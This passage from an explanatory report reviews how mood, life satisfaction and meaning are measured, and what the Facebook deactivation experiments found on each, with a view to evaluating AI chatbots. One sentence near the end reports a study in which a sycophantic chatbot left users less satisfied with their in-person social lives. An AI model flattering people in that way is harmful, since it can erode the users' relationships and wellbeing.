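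*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for using ordinal regression in human–computer interaction, the field that tests products on users. This method treats answers as ranked categories instead of numbers, but Bond and Lang's argument applies to it too. Ordinal regression models commonly assume that underlying satisfaction follows a bell curve, and *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) explains that two groups with such curves can be ranked unambiguously only if the curves are equally wide. A product that raises some users' satisfaction and lowers others' makes the curve wider, and stretching one end of the scale can then put either group ahead.

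One way to handle uneven spacing between the steps of a scale is to compare medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however the steps are spaced. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that many earlier results still hold if researchers read them as statements about the median. This is correct, but medians are not much use for detecting small effects. On an 11-point scale, the raw median will usually stay at 7 or 8 whatever a product does, which is why the OECD recommends averages.

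Another reply is that people don't use the scale in the ways needed to overturn most findings. For *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur asked 1,127 British and American adults to place the numbers 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant when rating their own lives. The researchers scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0 for equal steps to 1 for a single jump. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36% of those who passed the survey's checks said they wanted equal steps.

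Kaiser and Lepinteur reworked published wellbeing estimates and found that about 60% can change sign if any spacing between the points on the response scale is allowed. If the spacing is only as uneven as it is in people's actual use of the scale, 25% can change sign, and almost none of those were statistically significant at the 5% level. Results that only just reached that level could still lose their significance.

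A more technical reply comes from *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022), which shows that ordinary regressions can reveal a weighted average of a treatment's effects on people's underlying happiness, even though they can't rank groups by average happiness. The weighted average may count some people more than others, so the result is most reassuring when a product moves most people in the same direction.

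Bond and Lang's logic is right, but given the evidence on how people use scales, their conclusion is much too pessimistic for a well-run trial with a clear result. Researchers can also easily show the problem by publishing the share of each group that scores above each step of the scale, as well as the averages.

### Asking about meaning

Official surveys use the OECD's 0–10 "worthwhile" question, which lets people decide for themselves what makes an activity worthwhile. The question has been hard to translate. According to the OECD, some translations in a 2013 European survey led people to think it was about their accomplishments, or about whether what they did was futile.

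The Meaning in Life Questionnaire, which Michael Steger and colleagues published in 2006, has ten statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five measure the presence of meaning, for example "My life has a clear sense of purpose." The other five measure the search for it, for example "I am searching for meaning in my life." Each set has its own total, from 5 to 35. Scores taken a month apart correlated at 0.70 for presence and 0.73 for search.

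The presence and search scores should never be added together. A high search score may come from someone who feels lost or from someone contented and curious. If long talks with a chatbot raised users' search scores and left their presence scores unchanged, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the chatbot had unsettled them or got them thinking.

Carol Ryff's scales of psychological wellbeing cover much more than meaning. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, describe the six parts, each of which has its own score. People rate the statements from 1 to 7, and some of them describe a lack of the quality in question, so a high score requires disagreeing with those. One statement from each part gives an idea of the range:

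- Purpose in life: "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life."
- Autonomy: "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions" (agreement lowers the score).
- Environmental mastery: "I am quite good at managing the many responsibilities of my daily life."
- Personal growth: "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth."
- Positive relations with others: "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family and friends."
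- Self-acceptance: "I'm pleased with how things have turned out", said of the story of one's life.

Ryff's original version had 20 statements for each part, and a common short version has three. An AI assistant that ran someone's errands and made their decisions might raise their environmental mastery and lower their autonomy. A single total could hide both changes, so the separate scores are more useful for evaluating AI.

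Flourishing scales are broader still. Diener's Flourishing Scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 7, including "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life" and "People respect me". The Warwick–Edinburgh scale has 14 items about the past two weeks, such as "I've been feeling useful", and covers both feeling good and functioning well. In the OECD working paper *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) point out that neither scale came with much theoretical justification for its choice of items.

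A scale's name can also mislead. Respondents to the World Health Organization's WHO-5 Well-Being Index rate how often they felt cheerful, calm, vigorous, rested and interested in daily life over the past two weeks. A chatbot study that reports a gain in "wellbeing" on the WHO-5 has therefore mostly measured mood and energy.

### Forty-five measures, and how the OECD chose one question

Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, found that researchers had measured eudaimonic wellbeing in at least 45 ways, using at least 63 different constructs. Meaning, competence, autonomy and relationships appeared often, but the constructs also included volunteering, serenity, hope and doing new things. They cite an earlier review of five common questionnaires that found no element shared by all five. Two studies can therefore both report on "eudaimonic wellbeing" without measuring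 any of the same things.

Martela and Sheldon say the confusion comes from mixing up what people do with what they feel as a result. For example, volunteering is an activity, feeling competent is an experience, and life satisfaction is an outcome that both might improve. They recommend basing measures of eudaimonia on three psychological needs (autonomy, competence and close relationships), which don't include meaning.

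Abdallah and Mahoney made a similar distinction for the OECD before it updated its guidelines in 2025. They define eudaimonia as living in ways that tend to be good for a person in the long run and good for other people. Eudaimonic feelings are the desirable experiences that go with living this way, and only these belong in a survey of subjective wellbeing. Feeling carefree while drunk is not a eudaimonic feeling, because getting drunk does a person no lasting good.

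Abdallah and Mahoney proposed twelve elements and treated meaning, autonomy, relationships, and competence or accomplishment as central. The OECD cut the list to five: meaning, autonomy, competence, self-esteem and personal growth. It left relationships to future guidelines on social connection and grouped a question about hope with life evaluation. Its extended set of questions covers all five elements, but its core set includes only the "worthwhile" question.

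The OECD gives three reasons for keeping the question about meaning. First, meaning appears in almost every theory of eudaimonia, and people's answers about it differ enough from their answers about life satisfaction to add information. Second, a sense of meaning is associated with longer life, better health and closer friendships. Third, seven member countries already asked the question regularly, and changing it would have interrupted their data series.

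The third reason doesn't apply to an AI company that has no past records to preserve. Abdallah and Mahoney themselves find it hard to justify a single question on the evidence alone. In a large European survey, the elements of eudaimonia were no more closely correlated with each other than with life satisfaction. Women reported more meaning than men but less autonomy and accomplishment. A company worried that its assistant makes people feel less capable would learn little from the "worthwhile" question. It should add the OECD's questions on autonomy and accomplishment, which take well under a minute to answer.

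### The instruments compared

The judgements in the last column of the table are for a trial of a few thousand people who use the product most days. "Yes" means that a real effect of about 0.1 SD is plausible and that the instrument could detect it.

| Instrument | Items | Time frame | Most sensitive to | Could a four-week trial move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | A few per prompt | Now | Mood during and between sessions | Yes, with many prompts |
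| Day reconstruction | Several per episode | Yesterday | Changes in how people spend their time | Yes |
| OECD affect questions | 4 to 9 | Yesterday | Events of a single day | Yes, ideally over several days |
| PANAS | 20 | Researcher chooses | Energy and engagement, distress | Yes, but it may miss calm |
| SPANE | 12 | Past four weeks | General pleasant and unpleasant feelings | Yes, though memory and beliefs intrude |
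| WHO-5 | 5 | Past two weeks | Mood, energy and rest | Yes |
| 0–10 life satisfaction | 1 | "These days" | Work, relationships, health, standards of comparison | Yes, but expect a small effect |
| Cantril ladder | 1 | Now | Income and status, the imagined best life | Possibly |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | 5 | Present and life so far | Lasting circumstances | Possibly; two items will hardly move |
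| "Worthwhile" question | 1 | None given | Work, caring, volunteering | Possibly, if the product changes what people do |
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire | 5 presence, 5 search | Present | Purpose; reflection about it | Possibly; a rise in search is ambiguous |
| Ryff's scales | 18 to 120 | Mostly none given | Six separate qualities | Mastery or autonomy perhaps; the total probably not |
| Flourishing Scale | 8 | None given | Relationships, respect, purpose | Unlikely |
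| Warwick–Edinburgh scale | 14 | Past two weeks | Mood and functioning together | Yes, but it won't show which part moved |

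## Are these three different things, or one thing measured three ways?

People who feel good from day to day are usually also satisfied with their lives and find them meaningful. Some psychologists think the overlap is so large that researchers have been measuring one thing under several names. If so, an evaluator could ask users of an AI product whichever question is easiest to ask. This view is fairly well supported as an account of how people differ from one another, but much less so as an account of how a product affects them.

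### The case for one thing

Most of the evidence comes from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many survey answers by a few underlying quantities called factors. If the people who report cheerfulness also tend to report purpose and competence, one factor may account for most of the pattern. Researchers can also assume two factors, such as pleasure and eudaimonia, and estimate how closely they correlate. That estimate leaves out the random error in people's answers, so it is usually higher than the correlation between their actual scores. For a pair of scales, the equivalent correction is:

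corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Two scales with reliabilities of 0.8 whose scores correlate at 0.72 have a corrected correlation of 0.9.

In 2016, David Disabato and four colleagues published a study of 7,617 people from around the world. Their hedonic and eudaimonic factors correlated at 0.96 overall and above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. *Support for a general factor of well-being* (Longo, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) also gives the 0.96 figure.

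Flourishing scales give similar results. In *Measuring well-being: A comparison of subjective well-being and PERMA*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) surveyed 517 American adults. PERMA, a model of flourishing made up of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, correlated at 0.98 with a factor based on life satisfaction, happiness and negative emotion. Both sides included pleasant feelings, but the correlation was still 0.95 after the researchers removed the questions about happiness and positive emotions. They also looked for groups of people with unusual combinations of scores, such as high meaning and low satisfaction, but found only a low group, a medium group and a high group.

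Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, argue from such results for a general factor of wellbeing, which they compare to general intelligence. But they don't think its components are interchangeable. Positive affect and meaning in life often correlate at only 0.38 to 0.54. Disabato and colleagues advise researchers to choose broad or narrow measures according to their research question.

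### Where the highest correlations come from

Studies that compare hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing usually count life satisfaction as hedonic, but this report uses "hedonic" for affect alone. A correlation of 0.96 between hedonic and eudaimonic factors therefore doesn't show that affect and life satisfaction are the same. Some eudaimonic items are also about satisfaction, such as Ryff's self-acceptance statement.

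Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) tried to keep the concepts separate in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*. They ran three online surveys with 1,213 people in total, using a eudaimonia scale that includes items such as having realised one's creative or intellectual potential. After correcting for random error, they found that affect correlated at 0.79 with life satisfaction and 0.62 with eudaimonia, and that life satisfaction and eudaimonia correlated at 0.72.

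These correlations are high, but even at 0.79, about one person in five would be above average on one measure and below average on the other, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Yet when Margolis and colleagues analysed these three measures with two others, a single factor accounted for about 72% of the variation, so both sides of the debate could cite this study.

The correlations also depend on the statistical method. The highest figures come from a version of factor analysis that assigns each set of answers to only one factor. If self-acceptance is related to both pleasure and eudaimonia, this method can account for that only by raising the correlation between the two factors. Mohsen Joshanloo used a method that lets answers relate to several factors, and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.60. Goodman and colleagues tried a similar method on their data and still found 0.85, though the factors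 no longer matched the two models they had set out to compare. Engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed one factor, and relationships, satisfaction and pleasant feelings formed the other.

In *The full life revisited*, Mise and Busseri (2020) found that two factors fit the answers of 325 Canadian students well and one factor fit them badly. The students' combined hedonic scores correlated at 0.54 with their combined eudaimonic scores. But most of the students were women of about 19, and the single factor fit badly largely because the two eudaimonia questionnaires were so similar, so the result is weak evidence of a general division between pleasure and eudaimonia.

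Response scales can raise or lower the correlation between feeling good and functioning well. Longo and colleagues first analysed a survey of 41,461 Europeans and found that the two factors correlated at 0.76. Some of the survey's scales ran from low to high and others from high to low, which can split one factor into two if careless respondents don't notice. The researchers then gave 507 Americans nearly the same questions, all with one five-point scale, and the correlation rose to 0.97. They concluded that the mixed scales had created a false division. That is plausible, but a uniform scale can also inflate the correlation, because people who habitually give high numbers will give them to every question.

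Some of the overlap may arise because people give answers that make them look good. In the surveys by Margolis and colleagues, people who described themselves in socially desirable ways also scored higher on affect (a correlation of 0.49) and eudaimonia (0.48). Controlling for this tendency would lower the correlation between affect and eudaimonia from 0.62 to about 0.50. That may be too large a correction, because the test for socially desirable answers includes statements such as "I am very confident of my judgments", which happy people may honestly endorse.

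### Income

The best-known evidence that the measures differ concerns income. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to Gallup's daily survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during much of the previous day.

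Both kinds of wellbeing rose with income up to about $75,000 a year. Above that, only the ladder scores kept rising. People with household incomes over $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 points higher than those with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000, but their emotions were practically the same. The paper concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, reached a different conclusion using experience sampling. He collected 1.7 million ratings from 33,391 employed Americans, who reported how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Affect rose as steeply with log income above $80,000 as below it. Life satisfaction also rose with income and was more strongly correlated with it (0.17, against 0.09 for affect).

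Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they had disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they traced much of the disagreement to the yes-or-no questions. Among people with high incomes, positive affect averaged 89% of the maximum score, so the questions could measure little further improvement. When they reanalysed the experience-sampling data, affect levelled off at an income of around $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20%.

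Even that finding is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no strong evidence that it levels off. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* also cites American and German diary studies that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

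Income therefore seems more closely related to life satisfaction than to affect, but the split above $75,000 came at least partly from the questions used. The same thing could happen when evaluating an AI product. If nearly everyone already answers "yes" when asked whether they enjoyed yesterday, a chatbot that made their days better would appear to affect only their life satisfaction.

Using the ladder may also have widened the gap. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) found that a life satisfaction question correlates more strongly with flourishing than the ladder does, so researchers shouldn't treat the two measures as interchangeable.

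### Jobs, age and everyday activities

Other differences are harder to attribute to yes-or-no questions. *The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) used diaries from 21,736 participants in the American Time Use Survey. Participants rated their feelings during up to three activities and how meaningful each activity was, both on a scale from 0 to 6. They also placed their lives on the ladder.

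Unemployed people put themselves about 0.75 points lower on the ladder than people with jobs, but reported no less happiness and no more negative affect during their activities. Random error doesn't explain the contrast, because a happiness gap of the same size in standard deviations would have been about 0.6 points, and the study's margin of error was roughly 0.14 points. Dolan and colleagues note that a review of studies following people over time found that unemployment did lasting harm to affect as well, so the result may not hold everywhere.

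Ladder scores and meaning ratings differed by age in opposite directions. Compared with people in their early fifties, teenagers aged 15 to 19 placed their lives about 0.4 points higher on the ladder but rated their activities 0.76 points less meaningful. The ladder difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for health, income and other circumstances, but the difference in meaning remained.

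Kahneman and Deaton found another such case among college graduates, who rated their lives about 0.3 points higher on the ladder than non-graduates with similar incomes and circumstances but were more likely to have felt stressed the day before. In most of their comparisons, though, the associations ran in the same direction on every measure and differed only in strength. For instance, spending a day alone went with worse scores on all the measures but was much more closely tied to mood than to the ladder.

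The measures overlap much less for single activities than for people's lives as a whole. In the American diaries, how meaningful people found an activity explained 16% of the variation in how happy they felt during it and only about 1% of the variation in negative affect. Some of the unexplained variation is random error, because each rating came from one question. Still, people evidently do many things they find pleasant but not very meaningful, or worthwhile but stressful. Their motives overlap even less. In Mise and Busseri's study, how much students sought pleasure in the past week's activities correlated at only 0.19 with how much they sought to do something worthwhile, such as using the best in themselves.

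This matters for AI products because they often change how people spend their time. Spending an evening chatting with a companion app instead of volunteering could improve someone's mood but make the evening less meaningful, even if cheerful people generally find their lives more meaningful than gloomy people do.

### How a product can separate closely related measures

Both sets of findings can be true, and a simple model shows how. Suppose that each person's scores have two parts, one that affect and life satisfaction share and one that belongs to a single measure:

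affect = shared part + part specific to affect

life satisfaction = shared part + part specific to satisfaction

Let the shared part have a variance of 0.8 and each specific part a variance of 0.2, and let all the parts be independent. Each measure then has a variance of 1, so one point equals one SD. Only the shared part connects the measures, so their correlation is:

correlation = 0.8 ÷ √(1 × 1) = 0.8

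This is almost exactly what Margolis and colleagues found for affect and life satisfaction. Suppose a social media feed amuses everyone who uses it, which adds 0.1 to the part specific to affect, but also raises their standards for their own lives, which subtracts 0.1 from the part specific to satisfaction. Average affect then rises by 0.1 SD while average life satisfaction falls by 0.1 SD, which is a reversal.

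The correlation among users is still exactly 0.8, because every user's affect has risen by the same amount and every user's satisfaction has fallen by the same amount. The people with the best moods are still, for the most part, the most satisfied. Even if a researcher combined equal numbers of users and non-users in one analysis, the correlation would fall only to 0.796, too small a change to reveal that affect and satisfaction had moved in opposite directions.

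A different product might add 0.1 to the shared part, raising both measures by 0.1 SD. The correlation among its users would also be 0.8, so we can't tell from that figure whether a product raises both measures or raises one and lowers the other. Similarly, pupils who are good at maths tend to be good at physics, but moving an hour a week from maths to physics could still raise physics marks and lower maths marks.

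A very high correlation makes reversals somewhat harder to produce. If affect and life satisfaction correlated at 0.96, the part of each measure not shared with the other would have a variance of only 0.04. A change of 0.1 would be half of that part's standard deviation, compared with less than a quarter when the correlation is 0.8. Reversals would be rare if the changes products caused in people followed much the same pattern as the existing differences between people.

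The correlation between affect and life satisfaction across people gives little reason to expect a chatbot to change both together, because people differ partly in ways that a month with a chatbot is unlikely to change. In the surveys by Margolis and colleagues, the personality trait of negative emotionality, a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and volatile feelings, correlated at −0.79 with affect and −0.62 with life satisfaction. Multiplying these figures suggests that this trait alone could account for about 0.49 of the 0.79 correlation between the two measures. That is probably too high, since the personality questions also ask about feelings. But to the extent that temperament creates the correlation, the correlation is a poor guide to what happens when a product changes how someone spends their evenings without changing their temperament.

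The studies of income, jobs and age have a similar limitation. They compare different people, so they don't show what would happen to somebody who got a raise or lost a job. They make it plausible that something could affect one measure more than another, but they can't establish that any AI product does.

A general factor also doesn't justify combining the measures into one score. In the social media example, the average of affect and life satisfaction wouldn't change, so a company that published only the average would report that its feed had no effect on wellbeing.

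To learn how its product affects users' mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, a lab has to randomly assign people to use the product or not, and ask the same people about all three. If it has measured only mood, it can't use a correlation from the psychology literature to infer the effects on the other two.

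## What did the social media experiments find on each measure?

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 trial of Facebook that measured mood and life satisfaction in the same people, but not their sense of meaning. People who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly more satisfied with their lives, while their mood from moment to moment changed little, if at all. Yet half of the people asked wanted $100 or more to leave.

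### Paying people to leave Facebook

The researchers recruited American Facebook users with adverts for a study of "internet browsing". They asked 2,743 of them to name the smallest payment they would take to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which economists call willingness to accept. A computer had already chosen an offer for each person. Anyone who named less than their offer would be paid the full offer to stay off Facebook, and everyone else would keep their account and get nothing.

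This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly, because their answer affects whether they get the deal but not how much it pays. Someone who would have left for $60 but said $110, hoping for more, would have missed an offer of $102.

The researchers also used the offers to assign people at random. About a third of participants were offered $102, and nearly all the others were offered $0. Among the 1,661 people who had named a figure below $102, this randomly assigned 580 to leave Facebook and 1,081 to stay. The researchers checked profile pages several times a day and found that the accounts of those assigned to leave were inactive 90% of the time. Fewer than 2% of people in either group missed the final survey, so dropouts can hardly have distorted the results.

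Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, but also watched more television alone, and they spent less time on other websites and apps. So the trial compared using Facebook with this mixture of activities.

In the final survey, the researchers used three statements from the Satisfaction With Life Scale, reworded to cover the past four weeks. They also asked how happy, depressed, anxious and lonely people had been over the same period. To measure mood as it happened, they texted people one of three rotating questions each day, including how happy they felt right now, from 1 to 10. In the table, a positive number means people did better after leaving.

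| Outcome | Period covered | Effect of leaving Facebook (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Past four weeks | +0.12 | 0.04 |
| Happiness | Past four weeks | +0.08 | 0.04 |
| Less anxiety | Past four weeks | +0.10 | 0.05 |
| Less depression | Past four weeks | +0.09 | 0.04 |
| Less loneliness | Past four weeks | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| Happiness, by text | Right now | +0.06 | 0.04 |
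| Positive emotion, by text | Past ten minutes | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Less loneliness, by text | Right now | +0.01 | 0.05 |

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance. Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least about twice its standard error before they treat it as different from zero. The estimates for life satisfaction, recalled happiness, anxiety and depression all meet that threshold, but none of the estimates for the text-message measures do. The gain in life satisfaction was 0.56 points on a scale from 3 to 21.

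All the estimates in the table have the same sign, so they don't show one measure improving while another worsened. Facebook seems to have lowered life satisfaction a little without clearly changing momentary mood.

### A real difference, or noise and memory?

It is tempting to conclude that Facebook affects how people judge their lives more than how they feel. But the gap between the effects on life satisfaction and texted happiness is only 0.06 SD. If the chance errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

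√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

A gap of about one standard error often arises by chance. The errors are probably correlated, since the same people answered both sets of questions. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the gap becomes 1.5 standard errors, which could still be due to chance.

Noise in the text-message answers explains little of the gap. The messages rotated among three questions, so each person answered the one about happiness roughly eight times during the four weeks. Even if any two of those answers correlated at only 0.3, near the bottom of the range that Kapteyn and colleagues found for questions about yesterday, the average of eight would have a reliability of 0.77. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the effect only from 0.06 to about 0.07 SD.

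Beliefs can also affect how people remember their feelings, and about 80% of the people who left Facebook thought that leaving had been good for them. But memory can't have made much difference to the happiness results, because recalled happiness rose by 0.08 SD and happiness reported by text message rose by 0.06 SD. When Allcott and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was for, 35% in each group said the researchers wanted to show that Facebook was bad for people. The effects on them were similar to those on everyone else.

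The effects on life satisfaction and mood could still differ, since leaving Facebook could change the standard by which people judge their lives without doing much for their mood. A trial with this design would need roughly 6,000 to 12,000 people to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of 0.06 SD, depending on how closely the errors in the two estimates are related.

### The 2020 election experiments

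Two later experiments had enough people but included fewer questions. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis. The team offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week.

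Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. The researchers combined the three answers into an index, reversing the scores for depression and anxiety. The index improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram. On average, the effects on the three feelings were about as large as if 4 people in 100 had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is less certain because it isn't significant by the researchers' threshold after they adjust for the many other outcomes they tested.

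Among people who left Facebook, happiness improved by 0.064 SD, depression by 0.039 SD and anxiety by 0.028 SD. All three also improved among people who left Instagram, so the index did not combine effects in opposite directions.

The researchers didn't ask about life satisfaction or meaning, and an index of feelings alone can't show whether feelings conflict with either. More than 31,000 people completed the final surveys. One question about life satisfaction would have taken each person a few seconds and might have settled whether social media affects it more than it affects mood.

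Data from participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. More time offline therefore can't explain why leaving Instagram improved mood. The improvement from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

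### Looking for opposite signs

A smaller study comes closer to a reversal. In *The Burden of Online Friends*, Vanman, Baker and Tobin (2018) told some of their 138 participants to give up Facebook for five days and the others to use it as usual. Those who gave it up ended with less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva, but also with lower life satisfaction. Taken at face value, these results mean that Facebook made its users both more stressed and more satisfied with their lives.

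However, cortisol doesn't measure how people feel. Vanman said in a statement from his employer, the University of Queensland, that people's own ratings of their stress did not change. Their life satisfaction fell, and they apparently didn't notice the physical change.

The study was also very small. In *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025) counted 123 people in the study's data and found no report of whether anyone checked that participants had stayed off Facebook. With 123 people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 SD, or perhaps a third of an SD if it adjusts for people's earlier answers. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the size of the effect found in the 2018 experiment, which was in the opposite direction. When such a small trial finds an effect, it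 has probably overestimated the size and may even have the direction wrong by chance.

Another reason for doubt is that people in the comparison group, who kept using Facebook, reported an increase in wellbeing for no obvious reason, according to ZME Science. Five days may also be long enough to feel cut off from friends but too short to make other plans with them. Vanman called the research preliminary in a PsyPost article.

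Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials of going without social media, with 4,674 adults in total, and analyzed affect and life satisfaction separately. Most of the trials lasted a week. Going without social media changed positive affect by 0.03 SD (with a 95% confidence interval, or range of plausible values, from −0.11 to 0.16), negative affect by −0.01 SD (−0.13 to 0.10) and life satisfaction by 0.03 SD (−0.17 to 0.22).

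None of these effects differs significantly from zero, but the intervals are wide. The interval for life satisfaction includes both the 0.12 SD gain from the 2018 experiment and a loss of the same size. The analysis therefore can't show that giving up social media has no effect, or that affect and life satisfaction respond in the same way.

The intervals are wide partly because the trials disagreed, and partly because of how the researchers combined them. They used a method that assumes the true effect varies from one trial to another, in which:

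weight of a trial = 1 ÷ (variance due to chance + variance of true effects between trials)

For life satisfaction, the second variance was 0.05. A trial with 80 people also has a chance variance of about 0.05, so its weight is 10. The 2018 experiment had about 20 times as many people and a chance variance below 0.003, but its weight is only about 19. This weighting is reasonable if the small trials studied different effects, for example because they involved other platforms, but less so if they were simply worse trials. In one of them, only 13.7% of participants stayed off social media for the whole week.

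Allcott and colleagues, who ran the 2020 experiments, also averaged the results of seven earlier trials, weighting each only by its precision. They found that giving up social media improved wellbeing by an average of 0.11 SD, though this figure combines different wellbeing outcomes.

Individual trials are more useful than either average for finding reversals. In Denmark, Morten Tromholt found that people who left Facebook for a week had more positive emotions and were more satisfied with their lives. In the United Arab Emirates, Zahir Vally and Caroline D'Souza found that a week without social media increased negative affect and lowered life satisfaction. The two trials had opposite results, but in each, affect and life satisfaction improved or worsened together.

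### Purpose and the internet as a whole

None of these trials provides much evidence about meaning. Even happiness and life satisfaction get less attention than depression in research on social media, according to the World Happiness Report (2026).

Vuorre and Przybylski (2024) analysed data from 2,414,294 people in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021, with a sense of purpose as one of eight wellbeing outcomes. They ran 33,792 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as the outcome and the subset of the data. In 84.9% of them, people who had internet access or used the internet reported significantly higher wellbeing.

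This suggests that the outcomes broadly agree, but one could still be an exception. If the analyses were divided equally among the eight outcomes, each outcome would account for 12.5% of them. Since 15.1% of the analyses were not both positive and significant, every analysis of purpose could be among them. Separate results for each outcome are needed to show whether the measures agree.

The comparison also isn't an experiment. Vuorre told PsyPost that the study did not test whether someone who uses the internet every day would feel better if they stopped. People with internet access may be better off in other ways, which could raise their wellbeing even if the internet had no effect on it.

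The Facebook trials show how badly non-experimental comparisons can mislead. Before the 2018 experiment began, heavier users had lower wellbeing than lighter users, and the difference was about three times what the experiment's effect would predict. When Allcott and colleagues tried non-experimental methods on their 2020 data, the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign. The internet is also far broader than any one product. It gives people job adverts, medical advice and calls from their grandchildren, so its benefits are weak evidence about the effects of Facebook or a companion app.

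### What people would pay

The clearest conflict in the 2018 experiment was between the wellbeing measures and the money measure, which suggested that Facebook was very valuable to its users. After the researchers weighted their sample to resemble American Facebook users, the median price for giving up Facebook for four weeks was $100 and the average was $180. Multiplied by an estimated 172 million users, that average comes to $31 billion for the four weeks.

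In the surveys, however, leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD on an index of all the wellbeing questions. Among participants, an extra $10,000 of income was associated with wellbeing only 0.027 SD higher, so the improvement was about the same as the difference associated with $30,000 more income. That equivalent is large mainly because income and wellbeing are so weakly related, and it shouldn't be read as what leaving is worth. Still, people were asking for money to do something that, on average, slightly improved their lives by their own account.

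The price and the wellbeing effect come from partly different groups of people, because the 39% who wanted $102 or more weren't part of the comparison. They may get more out of Facebook than the people who were. Limited evidence from within the trial is mildly reassuring, since people who named higher prices didn't respond in a consistently different way from people who named lower ones.

Some of the conflict may arise because people value things that the wellbeing questions don't cover. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news, and some missed their online groups or being able to post about family birthdays. People may also have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. To test this, the researchers asked everyone how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a second four weeks, once before the first break and once after it. The amount fell by $14 to $18 (up to 14%)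 among people who had taken the break, relative to the change in the other group. This suggests that they had overestimated, but that this accounts for only a small part of the price.

The prices were unstable. After learning they would get $102 for the first break, many people raised their price for the second, apparently because the offer had become a reference point. Earlier studies that Allcott and colleagues cite produced different figures, from an average of $48 a month in an American panel to a median of $175 among European students. The wording of the question matters even more. Cass Sunstein found that the median person would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but would want $59 a month to stop. An AI company could therefore make its chatbot look almost worthless or very valuable by choosing which question to ask.

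Whether such prices measure welfare at all is a separate dispute. The results matter for evaluating AI because demand, mood and life satisfaction supported different conclusions about the same product. A company that looked only at demand would have called Facebook a great success. Mood reported by text message showed no clear effect, and life satisfaction indicated a small harm.

### Where social media is a poor guide to chatbots

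An algorithmically ranked social media feed is an AI product, but these experiments can't isolate the algorithm's effect. People who deactivated Facebook also lost their friends' posts, their groups and their event invitations. To learn how the ranking affects wellbeing, researchers would have to keep people on the platform and change only how it chooses and orders posts.

Facebook's value also depends on who else uses it. One participant said in an interview about leaving, "I felt very cut off from people that I like", and the researchers warn that the effects might be quite different if many people left at once. Someone who stops using a chatbot may lose something that feels like a friend, which could be just as painful, but they don't usually lose a way of reaching friends, so it wouldn't help if their friends left too.

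Comparison with others probably also matters less for chatbots, because they don't normally show people a stream of their classmates' weddings and new kitchens. But a chatbot could change what people expect of others by being more patient and flattering than anyone they know. This is consistent with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their in-person social life.

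Many of a chatbot's benefits may also come from outside the conversation. If an assistant helps someone finish work by five, the gain may come from the free evening, or from a promotion a year later, too late for a four-week trial to measure. Facebook has practical uses too, but most people don't use it for tasks like writing reports or learning calculus.

The biggest difference from a chatbot study may be that the Facebook trials took a product away from people who had built habits around it, so the results include both the relief and the discomfort of breaking a habit. Someone who starts using a chatbot for a study has no such habit and may enjoy the novelty for a while. A gain of 0.12 SD from stopping therefore doesn't imply a loss of 0.12 SD from starting, even for the same product. To measure the effect of taking up a chatbot, researchers have to assign some people to start using one.

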